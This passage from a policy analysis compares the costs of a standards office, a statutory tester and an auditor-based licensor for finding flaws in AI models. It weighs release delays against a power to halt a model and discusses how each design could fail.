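| Total yearly cost | $20 million | $100 million | $70 million |
| Extra flaws reported | 5 | 21 | 12.4 |
| Cost per extra flaw | $4 million | $4.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Flaws still hidden | 25 | 9 | 17.6 |

The costs per flaw are close. If the auditors reported everything they found, their cost would fall to $4.5 million per flaw, slightly below the statutory tester's. The standards office is cheapest per flaw but leaves the most flaws hidden, and moving from it to the statutory tester costs about $5 million for each additional flaw. Someone who thinks a typical flaw would do $50 million of harm should want the tester, but at $1 million of harm per flaw, none of the three is worth its cost.

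Whether releases must wait affects the result far more than who does the testing. Suppose developers fix 80% of the 21 flaws that the statutory tester reports, and a power to block releases would get the other 4.2 fixed. If every model waits two weeks, at $100 million per model per week, the delays cost $1 billion a year, or about $240 million per additional fix. That could be worth paying to fix a flaw that might help someone start an epidemic, but not to fix most others. If officials could hold only the one model that contained the unfixed flaws, the cost would fall to about $48 million per fix. On these numbers, a power to halt a model after a serious finding, as in the July FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, makes more sense than the approval that MONITOR would require for every advanced model.

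The designs also fail in different ways. Developers can ignore a standards office because it has no tests of its own to show that they are wrong. A statutory tester concentrates the expertise in one place, so the White House can suppress all of it by silencing the director. A licensor is harder to silence because several auditors work under it, but it has to be able to recognize a bad audit.

A licensor could check the audits by repeating some of them itself. Twenty testers would cost about $7 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate, and they would need the same access to unreleased models that a statutory tester has. Closing the US center in favor of private auditors would therefore mean rebuilding much of it.
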